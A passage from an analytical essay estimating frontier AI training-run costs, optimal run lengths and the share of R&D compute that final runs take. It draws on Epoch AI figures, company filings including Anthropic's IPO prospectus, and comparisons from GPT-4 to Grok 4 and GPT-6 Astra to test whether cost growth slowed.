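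A whole-site run might also need more text than developers can find. The formula used for Mythos gives about 430 trillion training tokens for 9 × 10^27 FLOP, while the forum analyst assumes that around 200 trillion unique tokens are available. A developer could repeat some data or make the model larger than the formula suggests, but either choice would waste part of the extra computing.

### How long a run can usefully last

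A developer with a fixed number of chips can still spend more by training for longer. Epoch AI estimated from 38 models that training times have been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

This growth can't continue for long, because a developer that waits can train with better methods and cheaper chips. Suppose a company has set a release date and is deciding when to begin. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computing, but it also commits the whole run to the methods and hardware of a month earlier. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together, these make a dollar of training about 4.05 times as effective after a year's wait. The value of a run that lasts *t* years is then proportional to:

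*t* × 4.05^(−*t*)

This expression is largest when *t* is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years, which is 8.6 months. Lengthening the run beyond that makes the final model worse than a later start would have:

| Length of run | Value relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

The table also suggests why a developer might stop well before the limit. A six-month run uses 30 percent less chip time than an 8.6-month run but loses only 6 percent of the value. A shorter run also leaves more time to fix mistakes before a competitor releases something better.

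The limit is uncertain, mainly because nobody has measured algorithmic progress precisely. Epoch AI's interval for the longest worthwhile run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It estimates that, on the current trend, training times will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall below six months. The calculation also assumes that progress is steady and that a run can't adopt improvements midway. Developers can add new chips during a run, so Epoch AI left the growth of training budgets out of its main calculation.

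The limit puts a rough ceiling of $2.2 billion on the cost of training Astra. OpenAI would have spent that much if it had kept 100,000 GB200s on the model for the full 8.6 months, using about 630 million GPU-hours. It would have needed a larger cluster to usefully spend much more on one run.

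## Final runs compared with all spending on research computing

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if training GPT-6 Astra cost $840 million, that would be less than 2 percent of the total. Part of the rest pays for serving customers, but final runs are a small part even of the compute used for research and development.

### What else R&D compute pays for

Much of R&D compute goes into designing the final run. Researchers train many small models to compare designs, data and training methods, then do larger trial runs, often called derisking runs, to see whether the results hold at larger scale. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* described judging experiments by cost and benefit. Useful results go to the people who decide on the big runs, so they are less uncertain when they commit the chips.

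R&D compute also covers synthetic data, failed runs, basic research, and models that the company never releases. A growing share goes to running the company's own models for its researchers and engineers.

Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs and while someone fixes a bug. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. If they account for 10 percent of the spending and run at 30 percent utilization while everything else runs at 15 percent, they use about 18 percent of the FLOP.

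### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent, or $480 million, went to final runs. The $5 billion is based on reports by The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for "research compute" amortized over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which implies $2 billion of research spending. It added this to the $3 billion for training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated training from research.

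Epoch AI counted the final runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. It used this later window because OpenAI pays for a run some time before releasing the model. GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million, four-fifths of the total.

The two-year schedule is a guess, but other schedules don't change the share very much:

| Assumed schedule | Research compute bought in 2024 | Total R&D compute | Share for final runs |
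|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1 billion | $4 billion | 12% |
| 2 years | $2 billion | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| 3 years | $3 billion | $6 billion | 8% |
| 4 years | $4 billion | $7 billion | 7% |

The cost of GPT-4.5 has a larger effect on final runs' share of spending on research computing. The share ranges from 6 to 17 percent as that cost varies across its 80 percent range, $205 million to $750 million, with the other models unchanged. With the highest cost and the one-year schedule, the share is 21 percent.

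The documents also relied on a projection for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI considers the totals roughly right because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly lost a lot of money, which fits compute spending of around $6 billion.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The other two estimates have a firmer denominator. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of each company's final runs, which they calculated mostly from FLOP. They used the same delay of one quarter between spending and release:

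| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Models released | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound, because it removes Hailuo from the final runs but not from the R&D compute. If Hailuo used a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, about the same as its share of revenue, the share for the other models would be 18 percent.

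MiniMax's $141 million is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three companies. Denain and Wu's figure covers four quarters, but Epoch AI gives $142 million of R&D compute for the first three quarters of 2025 alone. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the $142 million covers only nine months, and spending in the missing quarter was similar, the yearly total was about $189 million and the share was 17 percent.

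The main difficulty for Z.ai is timing, because its spending rose so fast that the assumed delay makes a big difference. The company spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $33 million for the second half of 2024. With a delay of two quarters instead of one, the same models would correspond to roughly $140 million of spending, and the share would be 19 percent. Delays can exceed one quarter, as with GPT-4.5, which came out about five months after its pretraining probably ended. Z.ai's figure also covers only fees to outside computing providers, so any research on hardware it owns would add to the total and lower the share.

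With any of these corrections, final runs still account for well under half of R&D compute. Nearly all the corrected estimates fall between 5 and 25 percent, which is too wide a range to treat 10 percent as a constant.

Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, as Anthropic says the company collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, and if MiniMax's share was really 17 percent, there is less of a difference to explain. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

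MiniMax and Z.ai both spent far more on computing for R&D than on computing to serve customers. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and 45 percent of those expenses were for R&D computing. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million in the first half of the year, and 59 percent of those expenses were for R&D computing. MiniMax spent $38 million on computing to serve customers, and Z.ai spent $9 million.

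### Anthropic's filed figures

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The filing gives total spending on compute and infrastructure, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports as $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. It does not say how much went to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that by subtraction:

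| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Disclosed |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Journalist's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Journalist's calculation |

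The figure in the last row is a minimum because Tom's Hardware subtracted the most that customers and free users could have used. It also covers more than R&D compute, since "internal use" includes Anthropic's staff using Claude for ordinary work.

On these figures, spending on research computing grew about fivefold in a year, while the total computing bill grew 3.8-fold. Research rose from about half of the bill to two-thirds, even though revenue grew 14-fold over the same period. A shortage of chips may explain part of this. Anthropic treats its chips as one pool and told investors that customers wanted more computing than it had. With more chips, it would probably have spent more on serving customers.

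The filing can also be used to check the press reports that outsiders previously relied on. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, based on reporting by The Information, had $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, or $6.8 billion together. The draft prospectus put the year's compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The press-based figure was only 7 percent too low, which is mildly reassuring about the OpenAI figures for 2024, since they came from the same kind of reporting. The press-based figure for total expenses was much further off, at $9.7 billion against $12.65 billion in the draft.

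Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the compute and infrastructure figures from the amended filing as $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $18.81 billion for the first nine months, against $4.38 billion in the same nine months of 2025. Other filed totals and ratios make it possible to work out the earlier quarters:

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | How the figure is obtained |
|---|---|---|
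| Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | First half minus Q2 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4 billion | A quarter of Q2 2026, after growth of 300 percent |
| Q3 2025 | $2.1 billion | Nine months minus first half |
| Q4 2025 | $2.9 billion | Full year minus nine months |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | First half minus Q2 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | Revenue divided by 2.08, the disclosed ratio of revenue to compute |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | Disclosed |

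Spending in the third quarter was 4.8 times that in the same quarter of 2025, but part of the rise came from higher prices. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the computing came from short-term commitments, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. The reported passages of the filing don't include the size of the premium. If it was 50 percent, the same computing would have cost $8.2 billion at contract prices, four times the spending a year earlier.

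The research share of the third-quarter bill is unknown. Anthropic may well have bought the short-term capacity mainly to serve customers, in which case that share fell from two-thirds.

These totals can also be used to check the estimates for Claude Mythos 5, whose pretraining might have cost from $630 million to $2.4 billion. Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on compute in the twelve months to March 2026, just before it previewed Mythos. If half to two-thirds of that was for research, the research budget was $5 billion to $6.5 billion. A $2.4 billion run would have taken 37 to 48 percent of that budget, a much larger share than at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai. A run of $630 million to $910 million would have taken 10 to 18 percent. So the highest estimate, which is based on H100s running in 16-bit arithmetic, is probably too high.

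### OpenAI's bill and the two growth rates

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the writer Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Around $17 billion, close to half of the costs, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

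That payment measures OpenAI's compute spending only roughly, because it may have covered other things and OpenAI could have bought computing elsewhere. Still, it fits the other evidence. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. At that rate, $50 billion in 2026 implies about $17 billion in 2025.

You's growth rate of 4x a year for Anthropic also agrees with the filed figures. Spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to $7.33 billion in 2025, a factor of 17 in two years, or about 4.1x a year. Both rates cover total spending, including the cost of serving customers, and neither measures how fast spending on final runs grew.

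The largest run's share of OpenAI's R&D compute may not have fallen since 2024, when GPT-4.5 took about 8 percent. Astra's $840 million would be just over 3 percent of research spending in 2026 if half of that year's $50 billion goes to research, but much of that money pays for work after Astra came out in September. At growth of 3 times a year, spending in the twelve months to June 2026 was about $29 billion. If half of that, $14.5 billion, went to research, Astra took about 6 percent. The length of its run is uncertain, so the share could be anywhere from 3 to 10 percent, a range that includes GPT-4.5's 8 percent.

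Comparing hardware gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* converts the data center capacity that OpenAI disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Astra's cluster, at roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, was 15 percent of that capacity, and it was used for Astra for only part of the year.

### How research spending can rise while the largest run does not

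The table applies OpenAI's share and MiniMax's published share to a hypothetical R&D compute budget of $6 billion, which is close to the minimum for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. It assumes that 80 percent of the money for final runs goes to the largest model, as it did at OpenAI in 2024.

| | Final runs take 9.6% | Final runs take 22.6% |
|---|---|---|
| All final runs | $580 million | $1.36 billion |
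| Largest final run | $460 million | $1.08 billion |
| Everything else | $5.42 billion | $4.64 billion |

At the lower share, the company's largest run would cost slightly less than the $490 million estimated for Grok 4, and at the higher share it would cost more than twice as much. An outsider who knew the company's exact budget therefore couldn't tell whether the run had set a cost record.

If the largest run's share of the budget falls, its cost grows more slowly than the budget. If the budget quadrupled in a year while the share fell from 22.6 to 9.6 percent, the largest run would cost only 1.7 times as much as before. If the share instead fell to a quarter of its earlier level, the cost would not grow at all.

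One reason a company might let the final run's share of spending fall is that experiments, particularly on reinforcement learning, have become a better use of chips. GPT-5 is the clearest example. According to Epoch AI, it used more development compute than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

Companies also release more models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, though Sacra says the last two are the same model with different safeguards. If a company does ten final runs at $200 million each, it spends $2 billion on them, but the most expensive run still costs $200 million. So final runs together can keep the same share of spending on research computing while the largest run's share falls.

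Internal use of models is newer and may be growing fastest. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Those prices include a large profit margin, so the chips cost OpenAI much less than that, and no company can sustain monthly doubling for long. But agents that write code and run experiments need computing both for themselves and for the experiments they start.

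A fall in final runs' share of research computing spending can also be temporary. A company that has just received new chips can use them for experiments immediately, but a larger final run takes months to prepare. Its R&D spending would rise first, and the cost of its largest run would catch up later.

### Whether financing limits further growth

A lack of money does not stop a company like Anthropic from doing a larger final run. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, enough for about 60 runs at even the highest cost estimate for Mythos 5. Anthropic then offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

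The data centers are much harder to pay for. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). About $70 billion is due within a year, and half of the total by the end of 2030.

So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of it buys Google's TPU chips, which a separate company owns and leases to Anthropic for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise,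 at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers, with Google backing the rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit on AI computing in the near term.

These deals are vulnerable because they rely so heavily on the suppliers. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, so they too are limited in how much of other companies' debt they can support. Anthropic's own credit is not strong. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that the investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to place the company just below investment grade.

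Lenders are betting on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup what it has committed to spend. If growth stalls, Anthropic would still owe most of that money, because many of the contracts require a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips.

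For now, chip supply is a tighter limit than money. Anthropic paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter, while it had more than $100 billion in the bank. New computing capacity worldwide is growing more slowly than OpenAI's or Anthropic's computing bill. The two companies can keep growing faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI thinks there is room for this because most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

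## Testing whether the growth trend held

A test of the growth trend has to follow individual training runs, because a developer's research budget can quadruple while its largest run hardly grows. The answer depends on the choice of runs and prices, and a careless choice of price can by itself determine whether the trend appears to have held.

### Which models to follow

The cost of the record run shows how much the biggest spender paid, but it stays flat for many months and then jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* deals with the same problem in benchmark scores. One of its methods carries the best score forward day by day, and another draws a straight line between successive records, so that a burst of releases alone doesn't look like faster progress.

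The 2.4 baseline describes a wider group, the ten largest models by compute at any time. Cottier and colleagues got similar rates with the top 3, 5 or 20. Their fitted line runs through the middle of the group, so the record run normally sits above it. It is therefore fair to compare growth from one record to the next with the line's growth, but not a record's cost with the line's level.

A series of the best-performing models would have shown much slower cost growth. Most leading models up to September 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Renting three times GPT-4's compute would cost about $120 million, compared with about $78 million for GPT-4 itself, which implies growth of at most 1.2 times a year. Over almost the same period, the record rose about sixfold.

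Reused pretraining complicates all of these series. Cottier and colleagues excluded fine-tuned versions of models they had already listed, to avoid counting the same run twice. If Grok 4 is Grok 3's pretrained model with more reinforcement learning, applying that rule strictly would exclude Grok 4 and leave Grok 3 as the record for 2025.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 2.32 years later. The yearly growth factor is the ratio of the two costs raised to the power 1 ÷ 2.32. With the commonly quoted figures of $40 million and $490 million, the ratio is 12.25 and growth comes to 2.9 times a year. Other pairs of figures for the same two runs give lower rates:

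| GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million, amortized | $490 million, rental | 2.9 times |
| $40 million, amortized | $340 million, amortized | 2.5 times |
| $78 million, rental | $490 million, rental | 2.2 times |

The first row mixes two measures of cost. (Epoch AI's own amortized estimate for Grok 4 is also $490 million, but it writes off the hardware faster than the GPT-4 estimate does.) That row suggests that growth sped up from the 2.4 baseline, while using rental prices throughout suggests that it slowed a little. The two results differ only because they measure the cost of the runs differently.

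Cottier and colleagues estimate GPT-4's amortized training cost at $40 million. They are 90 percent confident that the true cost of a model trained on GPUs is between 0.3 and 4 times their amortized estimate, so GPT-4 could have cost between $12 million and $160 million.

The $78 million estimate for GPT-4 is harder to trace. It is usually credited to Stanford's AI Index for 2024, which published rental-based estimates made with Epoch AI. Two rough checks support it. Cottier and colleagues found that rental costs averaged about twice amortized ones, which would put GPT-4 at about $80 million. GPT-4 also reportedly ran on A100s, whose 16-bit peak is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 30 percent utilization, its 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take 62 million GPU-hours, so $78 million would be $1.25 an hour. That is between the $1.18 that DeepScaleR's developers paid and the $1.71 implied by the rental estimate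 for BLOOM.

The second and third rows still differ because renting cost about twice as much as owning for GPT-4, but only about 1.4 times as much for Grok 4. Rental prices therefore understate how much more hardware time developers used. An amortized series is better for this period, provided it writes off hardware at the same rate throughout.

The dollar year matters least. Removing inflation of 3 percent a year lowers 2.5 to 2.4 and 2.2 to 2.1.

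### The record since GPT-4

The table adds GPT-6 Astra to the comparison, using the estimates from earlier sections. Astra has no amortized cost estimate, so its figure is its estimated rental cost multiplied by the H100's ratio of amortized to rental cost ($1.37 to $2.00). The compute figures are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Rental cost | Amortized cost | Yearly growth since GPT-4, rental | Yearly growth since GPT-4, amortized |
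|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $78 million | $40 million | | |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $400 million | $270 million | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | $340 million | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No estimate | $840 million | $580 million | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |

On amortized cost, the growth rate for every record falls within the 90 percent interval for Cottier and colleagues' trend, 2.0 to 2.9 times a year. On rental cost, their baseline is 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.1, and Astra is just below it. No row is near 3.5 times a year.

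Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, might have set a cost record between GPT-4 and Grok 3. Cottier and colleagues put its amortized cost at $30 million, less than GPT-4's, but Google's TPUs had no market price, so they had to estimate one. They valued each TPU v4 at about $5,200, the geometric mean of its estimated manufacturing cost, about $2,200, and the $12,100 that a GPU of equal performance would have cost. At the GPU-equivalent price, Gemini Ultra would have cost nearly $70 million and held the record for over a year.

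A long gap between cost records doesn't necessarily mean that growth has stopped. At the end of 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, no model's estimated cost had exceeded GPT-4's, if the $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra is used. Growth of 2.4 times per year would have raised the record nearly fivefold by then. Grok 3 came out seven weeks into 2025 at almost seven times GPT-4's amortized cost, slightly above the trend.

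### Projecting to the end of 2026

If Grok 4's $490 million cost was on trend, growth of 2.4 times a year would bring the record training cost to about $1.3 billion by Astra's release and $1.7 billion by December 2026. Growth of 3.5 times a year would bring it to $2.1 billion and $2.9 billion. The central estimate for Astra is about half of the lower December projection and 29 percent of the higher one.

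The length of Astra's run could explain part of the gap. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s costs $8.4 million a day at $3.50 per GPU-hour, so a run would reach $1.3 billion after about 160 days and $2.1 billion after about 250. A 160-day run is within the 60 to 180 days considered earlier. A 250-day run would have had to begin before the end of 2025, and it is close to the 8.6 months beyond which Epoch AI thinks a run stops being worthwhile.

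Starting the projection from GPT-4 changes the result again, putting Astra below the trend on both measures of cost. GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million, growing 2.4 times a year, reaches $840 million in September 2026, compared with an estimated $580 million for Astra. GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million, growing 2.5 times a year, reaches $1.9 billion, more than twice Astra's central estimate of $840 million. That estimate matches the amortized projection only by coincidence, because it is a rental cost.

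The hourly price affects the result as much as the starting point does. At the market rate of about $5.65 an hour for a B200 in August 2026, a 100-day run on Astra's cluster would cost $1.4 billion, slightly above the lower projection. At the $7.99 that cloud companies posted in November, it would cost $1.9 billion, close to the higher projection. OpenAI almost certainly didn't pay those prices for 100,000 chips under a long contract, but an analyst who used them would find no slowdown.

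### No larger run, or no larger estimate?

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but this only shows that it had not published an estimate for a larger one. If there were no larger run, costs would have gone 17 months without growth by December, and average growth since GPT-4 would fall to 1.6 times a year on rental cost or 1.8 on amortized cost.

OpenAI has called Astra its largest run ever, which makes it larger than GPT-4.5 but not necessarily larger than Grok 4. If the cost estimates of $300 million to $800 million for Grok 4 and $500 million to $1.5 billion for Astra are treated as 80 percent ranges, there is about a five in six chance that Astra cost more than Grok 4, but only about a one in seven chance that it cost more than the $1.3 billion on the lower projection.

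Other candidates for a record run include Claude Mythos 5, Gemini 4 and Grok 5, though there is no chip count from which to estimate the cost of the last two. If four developers had each made a run with the same one in seven chance as Astra of passing $1.3 billion, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 45 percent.

Some runs finish long before the public hears of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that outside evaluators found three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. OpenAI has published a measurement for an internal model it had not released. Neither company has said what any of these models cost to train.

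OpenAI could have paid for a run at the higher projection of $2.9 billion, which is about a fifth of what it may have spent on research computing in the twelve months to June 2026. Such a run would have been unusual, because that share is more than double what GPT-4.5 took in 2024. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest planned run is better evidence that it didn't make one, but that decision isn't evidence about its competitors.

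### How missing data bend the series

Missing cost estimates distort the trend most at the recent end of a series, where they make growth look slower than it was. They affect the top ten as well as the record, because when a large run is missing, a smaller one takes its place. Suppose the ten largest models of a year each cost $500 million, but five have no estimate and are replaced in the top ten by five $100 million models. The geometric mean falls from $500 million to $224 million, a drop equal to about eleven months of growth at 2.4 times a year.

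Data on training compute and cost was sparse even when developers disclosed more than they do now. Cottier and colleagues began with a database of 796 notable models, of which only 276 had a compute estimate and fell within the study's period, from October 2015 to the end of 2023. They could estimate training cost at rental prices for 36 of the 41 frontier models they selected. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but a listing without a compute figure doesn't help measure the growth trend.

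Disclosure can also bias the record upward, because some companies have more reason than others to talk about their hardware, and the known record runs partly reflect which companies wanted to publicize theirs. xAI advertised the size of Colossus and the growth in its training, which is largely why outsiders could estimate Grok 3 and Grok 4. Anthropic, by contrast, said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

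Treating the highest of several uncertain estimates as the record adds another upward error. If three runs cost the same and each estimate were as uncertain as the one for GPT-4.5, the highest would exceed the true cost by about half on average. Something like this may have happened in 2025, since the estimates for GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 all fall between $390 million and $490 million. If so, the projections from Grok 4 are too high, and Astra's shortfall is smaller than it looks.

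### What a few uncertain points can show

After one year, a cost growing at the higher baseline rate of 3.5 times a year is only 1.5 times as high as one growing at the lower rate of 2.4 times a year. The gap takes almost three years to reach a factor of three, which is the margin of error on one of Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates, so comparing two runs a year apart isn't enough to distinguish the rates.

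The next table combines the 0.3 to 4 times range for GPT-4 with the ranges above for Grok 4 and Astra, treating their errors as independent. If the estimates share a mistake, such as assuming the wrong price for both runs, the errors would partly cancel and the ranges would be somewhat narrower.

| Comparison | Years apart | Central growth rate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Grok 4, amortized | 2.3 | 2.5 times a year | 1.3 to 4.7 |
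| GPT-4 to Astra, amortized | 3.5 | 2.2 times a year | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| Grok 4 to Astra, rental | 1.2 | 1.6 times a year | 0.7 to 3.6 |

The comparison from GPT-4 to Astra has the narrowest range because it spreads the errors over the most years. It is the only one of the three that counts against growth of 3.5 times a year, though only by a small margin. If an undisclosed run cost more than Astra, that evidence would be weaker still.

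The growth rate from Grok 4 to Astra matters most for deciding whether the trend held in 2026, but it is also the least certain. Its range includes both baselines and a fall in the record's cost, so the central rate of 1.6 suggests a slowdown but does not establish one. Better information about how long Astra's training lasted would help more than refining the method further.

These ranges describe growth between two individual runs. The older baseline's interval of 2.0 to 2.9 is narrower because it describes the average trend across 41 models, and individual models can fall far from that trend. If the record cost grew 1.6 or 3.5 times in one year, that alone would not refute an average of 2.4.

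### How a long average hides a recent change

Epoch AI's November 2026 growth rates, 3.5 times a year for cost and 5 times a year for compute, are weak evidence that growth continued in the last year. Both are fitted to seven years of data, starting in 2020, so a slowdown in the last of those years would lower them only slightly.

A complete 18-month halt in growth would be hard to notice in the published rate. If the cost of frontier runs had grown 3.5 times a year from the start of 2020 to the middle of 2025 and then stopped growing, a straight line fitted on a logarithmic scale through the end of 2026 would still show growth of 3.0 times a year, assuming models were spread evenly over time. If compute had grown 5 times a year and stopped at the same point, the fitted rate would be 4.1 times a year, which is inside Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 4 to 6.

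An acceleration would be equally hard to detect. If the doubling time had halved in mid-2025, raising growth from 3.5 to about 12 times a year, the fitted rate would rise to only 4.1 times a year.

The published rates are at least consistent with each other. Dividing compute growth of 5 times a year by the 1.49-fold annual gain in chip performance per dollar gives cost growth of 3.4 times a year, with a range of 2.7 to 4.0 across the interval for compute growth. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the chip figure covers only the period since 2023 and all three rates come from the same organization.

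Because chip performance per dollar improves in jumps, most recently with Blackwell, cost growth can be uneven too. If training compute grows fivefold in a year, the cost also grows fivefold if performance per dollar stays flat, but only 2.5-fold if it doubles. Cost growth could therefore have slowed in 2025 and 2026 even if compute growth did not.

The compute estimates suggest that this is not the whole explanation. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute grew by a factor of 3.9 a year, or 3.2 if Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is too high and utilization was a typical 35 percent. Dividing by 1.49, the annual growth factor in compute per dollar, gives cost growth of 2.1 to 2.6 times a year, close to the rates calculated directly from costs. If compute had grown 5 times a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. A 100-day run on Astra's cluster would use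 less than that, between 6.5 × 10^26 and 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

Growth may have been faster before GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments, at $4 million, compared with $90 million for GPT-4. OpenAI published the two less than three years apart, so the cost grew by a factor of about 3.0 a year, compared with 2.5 from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is what one would expect if the 3.5 average reflects the early 2020s more than recent years.

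Published growth rates can also be inconsistent. In September 2025, Epoch AI's database page described training costs as doubling every eight months and growing 2.4 times a year. But doubling every eight months is growth of 2.8 times a year, and growth of 2.4 times a year means doubling about every nine and a half months. A run whose cost implied growth between 2.4 and 2.8 times a year would be above trend by one figure and below it by the other.

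### The case for acceleration

Astra would have to have cost more than $1.4 billion for the record rental cost of a training run to have grown faster since Grok 4 than its baseline of 2.5 times a year. Reaching that cost would have taken about 168 days on the full cluster, which is near the top of the plausible range. The case for acceleration therefore rests mostly on faster improvement in the models themselves, rather than on cost.

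One piece of evidence is OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on its own code and expressed as log-perplexity. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

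More compute alone could hardly have made loss fall seven times faster. Over a limited range, each equal drop in loss takes about the same multiple of compute. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing 5 times a year before 2026, it would then have had to grow by a factor of 5^7, or nearly 80,000, each year. Either OpenAI's pretraining compute had barely grown before then, or better methods produced much of the recent gain, and probably both are true. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

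That pattern fits a pause in pretraining followed by a recovery, and it is poor evidence that pretraining has stopped producing gains. It also does little to show what the recovery cost. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same, but OpenAI released them 14 months apart. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, as Epoch AI estimates, GPT-5.5 could have reached that score with less than a third of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute. Or OpenAI may have gained less from better algorithms and spent more. The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Zvi mentions a concern, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and he says OpenAI admits that the test data are limited.

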